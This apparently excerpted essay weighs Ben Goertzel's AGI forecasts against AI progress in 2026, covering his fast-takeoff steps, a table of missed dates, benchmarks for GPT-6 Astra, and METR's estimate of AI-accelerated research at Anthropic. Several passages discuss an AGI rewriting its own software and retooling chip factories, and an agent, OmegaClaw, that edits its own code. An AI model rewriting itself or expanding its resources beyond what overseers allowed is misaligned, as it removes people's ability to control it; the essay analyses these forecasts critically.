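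The closest thing to a test is OmegaClaw, the AI agent that encouraged Goertzel so much. It combines an LLM with Atomspace memory and some logical reasoning, and runs on about 200 lines of MeTTa. He said that it remembers people and its own past mistakes, and that it showed far more ability than he thought he had put in. He conceded that this was a subjective impression that benchmarks did not necessarily show.

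### From human level to superintelligence

Goertzel's argument for a fast takeoff begins with an AGI that can program and do engineering as well as people can. He set out the steps to Shapira:

1. The AGI rewrites its own software to use its existing hardware 10 to 100 times more efficiently.
2. Meanwhile it adjusts existing chip factories to make chips better suited to AGI. After another year or two, these bring "another couple orders of magnitude", or about 100 times.
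3. At some point it may invent an entirely new kind of hardware.

The first two steps multiply to a combined factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expects the AGI to be significantly superhuman within six to twelve months and "way superhuman" after another one or two years. The whole process would take one and a half to three years, close to the "few years" he allowed in 2001 and again in Panama.

He gave no measurements for these gains. He argued that LLMs already program well and that a very capable AI would find a great deal to improve in software like the Linux operating system. The room for improvement probably depends on the kind of AGI. He had told Koetsier that engineers had already optimized today's hardware and software very well for neural networks, but much less for the other methods he wants to use. Hyperon might therefore have a hundredfold gain available, while an AGI made mostly of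 neural networks would have to get much of its gain from new algorithms.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let the same hardware run a thousand copies of the AGI, or one copy a thousand times faster, but it wouldn't by itself make the AGI a thousand times more intelligent. The fast copy would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, which would be an enormous advantage on any problem that can be solved by steady work. It would help much less with a search that doubles in size at every step. With 1,000 times the computing power, such a search could go only about ten steps further, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and with 10,000 times it could go about thirteen. Goertzel said in the same debate that "you can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems". To become smarter as well as faster, the AGI would have to use the extra capacity to discover better ways of thinking, and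 his figures don't show how quickly it could do that.

Novella's objection to the takeoff was that better code is not enough, because hardware and training data also limit what an AI can do. The same applies to anything the AGI has to wait for, such as experiments or new chips. If thinking becomes k times faster but a share w of the original work is waiting that cannot be shortened, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

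If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project only 9.9 times faster, and thinking 10,000 times faster barely improves on that.

Goertzel's best answer is that the first step needs no new chips. An AGI can test most changes to its software on the computers it already has, and each gain in efficiency frees capacity for more tests. The first six to twelve months are therefore the more defensible part of his schedule. The objection is stronger against the next year or two, when the AGI would be changing factories, because even a small adjustment there takes months to show up in finished chips.

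Goertzel himself expects a delay because the AGI might be careful about changing itself. Without that caution, he said, the first large jump might take a week. He compared the AGI to a person who could upgrade their brain with a soldering iron but would hesitate for fear of damaging it. OmegaClaw, which can rewrite its own code, has already had this problem on a small scale. It occasionally disabled itself with its own changes, until the team had it try each one on a clone first.

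A barely human-level AGI would have good reason to be cautious about modifying itself. Goertzel has spent much time on the mathematics of whether a system keeps its goals as it does so. He convinced himself that a superintelligence could keep its goals, because it would have the resources to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not show this for a system near human level, which would be making the first and least predictable changes. He also doubts that its owners would let it proceed slowly if rival governments each had one, since each machine would have to upgrade itself faster than the others.

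## How the forecasts compare with AI in December 2026

Goertzel has forecast a date for human-level AI or the Singularity about a dozen times since 2001. The table shows the condition he attached to each forecast and how far ahead the date was when he gave it.

| Made | Condition | Date given | Years ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | New funding for Webmind's team | about 2004 to 2005 | 3 to 4 | Passed, no investor |
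| 2006 | People "really, really try" | Singularity by 2016 or 2017 | 10 | Passed |
| 2007 | A concerted effort to fund the field | 2020 | 13 | Passed |
| 2007 | Enough money for Novamente, and some luck | about 2012 | 5 | Passed |
| 2009 | "if we really tried" | Singularity by 2016 | 7 | Passed |
| About 2011 | Adequate funding for OpenCog | 2019 to 2021 | 8 to 10 | Passed, partly funded |
| 2014 | People "really, really try" | Singularity by 2024 | 10 | Passed |
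| 2016 | None | "may be decades" | Not stated | Open |
| Early 2024 | None | 2029 or 2030, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 5 to 6 | Open |
| Autumn 2024 | None | late 2027 to late 2029 | 3 to 5 | Open |
| January 2026 | None | 2027 or 2028 | 1 to 2 | Open |
| May 2026 | None | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 3 | Open |

Every calendar date Goertzel gave before 2020 has passed without his forecast coming true. All of those forecasts depended on money or effort that mostly never came. In his talks and essays from 2006 to 2014, he kept predicting that the Singularity was seven to ten years away. Since early 2024 his central date has stayed close to 2029, so the time remaining has fallen from five or six years to about three.

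Sceptics have long complained that forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* found evidence that people do tend to put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. A later Oxford study of the same data, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), found past dates "all over the map", with no convergence and no visible difference between experts and non-experts.

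Goertzel was more optimistic than that, but his predicted dates moved later in the same way until 2014. The complaint doesn't fit his recent forecasts, because he has kept the same date, 2029, as it has come closer. But he has done so for only two years, and it is easy to keep a date that is still three years away. His consistency will mean more if he still predicts 2029 in 2028.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish timelines, which give a date for a milestone, from plans, which claim that a particular project will succeed if carried out. Goertzel mostly offered plans before 2020 and has offered timelines since. Their finding that expert judgement is unreliable concerns timelines, so it counts against his 2029 forecast more directly than against his earlier dates. They judged Kurzweil, who originally proposed 2029, more favourably. Volunteers checked the predictions in one of his earlier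 books and found them surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate.

### Whether AGI is already here

Some people in the industry say AGI has already arrived, which would mean Goertzel's date was too late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that OpenAI's president thought it qualified. Brockman left it to others to decide, and OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips, more than 100,000 of them, and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Huang had already made the same claim in March, as Kahn (2026) described in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says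 ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, answered Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Marcus and Brundage would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, also quotes Marcus calling the model, Astra, "pretty impressive" and apparently a genuine advance.

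The AGI Society responded on 10 September by assessing Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. The society isn't neutral, since Goertzel leads it and is building a rival kind of AI, but it took its figures from the organisation that ran the main test and from OpenAI.

That main test is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9 percent when the software connecting it to the test, called a harness, preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness. This is a good reason not to compare that score with other models' standard scores. But a person taking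 the test also remembers their earlier reasoning, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what the whole system can do.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the number of actions shows how much experience a system needed, which a pass rate does not measure. Learning quickly in a new situation is an important part of what Goertzel means by general intelligence. ARC Prize nevertheless told Information Age that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the test measures adaptability, which is only one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

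Astra's other scores were uneven. It got 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, which is a score very few people could match. But it got 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests working from a command line. Such uneven abilities make it hard to say whether a system's overall ability "roughly matches" a person's.

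The society's list also includes two older tests much closer to everyday life. In the coffee test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and work out how to make coffee. In the robot student test, proposed by Goertzel, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as other students and earns a degree. Astra's mathematics score is weak evidence of whether it could pass either test. The society noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

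Whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on the definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision" as the first stage of AGI. That is close to what most researchers call narrow AI. Goertzel's 2024 standard, a really smart human on their best day, is far higher. Astra meets it in mathematics but not in every field.

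### The milestones and who reached them

The OpenCog roadmap's milestones included theorem proving, a virtual assistant, a household robot and an artificial scientist. Other people have reached some of these, mostly with LLMs.

AI has advanced furthest in theorem proving. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. According to the AGI Society, an unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra then rewrote it so that a computer could check each step, and verified it.

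AI companies have also built the virtual assistant, although Astra still makes many mistakes when it acts on its own, as its computer-use scores show. The household robot is further off. In January 2026, Goertzel wrote that the move from impressive demonstration videos to a robot helper in every home would not be complete that year.

As for the artificial scientist, AI already produces major results in mathematics, where a computer can check the work, but it has not yet replaced human scientists, even in AI research.

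These achievements come from several systems. The society points out that the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence of the abilities of OpenAI's unreleased model, not necessarily Astra's. Goertzel's forecast is about a single mind with broad abilities, so a list of the best results from every company overstates how close any one system has come.

### What LLMs lacked, and what Hyperon has shown

Goertzel bases his case for Hyperon on his view that LLMs lack grounding, long-term memory, continual learning and creativity. Developers have made progress on at least three of these.

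Formal proofs provide strict grounding, because the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow. Marcus also reported that Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world during some of its most impressive work. He said he felt vindicated, because he had argued for such models for nearly a decade. Goertzel could also claim vindication, since combining neural networks with explicit symbols is a large part of his design.

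Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when it kept its earlier reasoning, with no change to the model itself. This memory only works within a task, while Hyperon is meant to keep a lifelong record. Still, the gain suggests that ordinary software around an LLM can make up for some of what the LLM lacks.

The strongest of Goertzel's four criticisms is still the one about continual learning. Astra can learn the rules of a new environment while working in it, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model permanently learns from the experience. His criticism about creativity now looks the weakest. He said LLMs only recombine their training material in a shallow way, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which would be hard to do through shallow recombination.

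Scaling alone may still not lead to AGI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported by Fortune (2025), more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Today's best systems also combine an LLM with tools, memory and proof checkers, which gives some support to Goertzel's general claim that progress needs several methods. But the LLM does most of the reasoning in these systems, and in 2023 he and his colleagues ruled out reaching human-level AI with any system centred on LLMs.

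Hyperon has no comparable results, although in 2020 Goertzel hoped for a convincing demonstration by 2025. His best evidence in May 2026 was his own impression of the agent OmegaClaw. OmegaClaw also contains an LLM, so we can't tell from its successes how much the rest of the design contributes. A useful experiment would be to run the same LLM on the same tasks with and without Hyperon's memory and logic.

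### His nine predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Goertzel published nine predictions for the year. Four are definite enough to check.

Goertzel's best forecast was that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems, "possibly including progress" on the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution concerns one of the seven. AI has also solved hundreds of other open problems, so he was right and, if anything, too cautious.

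He also expected assistants with long-term memory that could manage complex projects and act on their own towards a user's goals. This has partly happened. Agents now do a lot of work independently, but Astra's scores on OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are too low for someone to let it do important work unsupervised.

His prediction about robots was more ambitious. He expected humanoids that could move through homes and offices without confusion and "reliably fetch items, open doors, and assist with basic physical tasks". Astra's published results don't help grade this prediction because they come from tests of reasoning, computer use, science and professional work, rather than physical tasks.

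Goertzel called AGI in 2026 "possible, not probable". AGI has not arrived by his own standard, which is consistent with that forecast, though Huang and Brockman would say it has.

The other five concern surprising art, trustworthy business analysis, long animation, help with running organisations, and translation for neglected languages. Their only measurable threshold is the eight-second limit on video clips, a very low bar for what he called "cohesive long-form animation". The rest depend on words such as "genuine" and "real progress", so two people could grade them differently based on the same product.

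### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The fast takeoff Goertzel forecasts begins with an AGI that improves its own software. Nobody can test that yet, but there are now measurements of how much AI speeds up research at the companies building it.

The most detailed assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

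Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

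Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own account was roughly similar. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

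The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that METR's report implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

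A rough calculation shows how this compares with Goertzel's first step, in which an AGI makes its software 10 to 100 times more efficient within six to twelve months. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have been tripling the efficiency of AI software every year. Then

normal time for a gain of g = ln(g) / ln(3) years

A tenfold gain would normally take about 2.1 years and a hundredfold gain about 4.2. Achieving these gains in twelve months would require progress at 2.1 to 4.2 times the normal rate, and achieving them in six would require 4.2 to 8.4 times. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is already close to the bottom of this range, with people still doing much of the research. The comparison is loose because METR measured gains in capability, not efficiency, but the slower version of Goertzel's first step, a tenfold gain in twelve months, no longer looks far-fetched.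 A hundredfold gain in six months would still need a speed-up about four times as large as METR's estimate.

### Other forecasters

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than Goertzel's human-level AGI, so if it happens, even a forecast of 2029 for human-level AGI will have been too late.

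Their forecast has moved quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 percent chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. In his version of their model, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so the case for 2027 and the best evidence for a fast takeoff both depend heavily on data that Anthropic has mostly withheld.

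A much larger panel expects a long wait for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of its LEAP panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists.

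The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 percent chances gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, ten years after Goertzel's date. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The two medians were 24 and 21 years away, within the 15 to 25 years that the Oxford researchers found common in past forecasts.

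The panel's short-term forecasts appear too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a model with 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure.

Todd found larger errors in forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, including his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, roughly 28 years after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. These errors are a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but they don't show how much earlier,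 because mathematics is unusually easy for a computer to check and the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job in the economy.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, forecasts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that forecast a year from now. Goertzel's forecast has the same problem, while the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project at least describe what they are forecasting.

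The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, whereas Goertzel's early dates depended on someone speeding it up. The project's forecasters themselves want the whole industry to pause, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.
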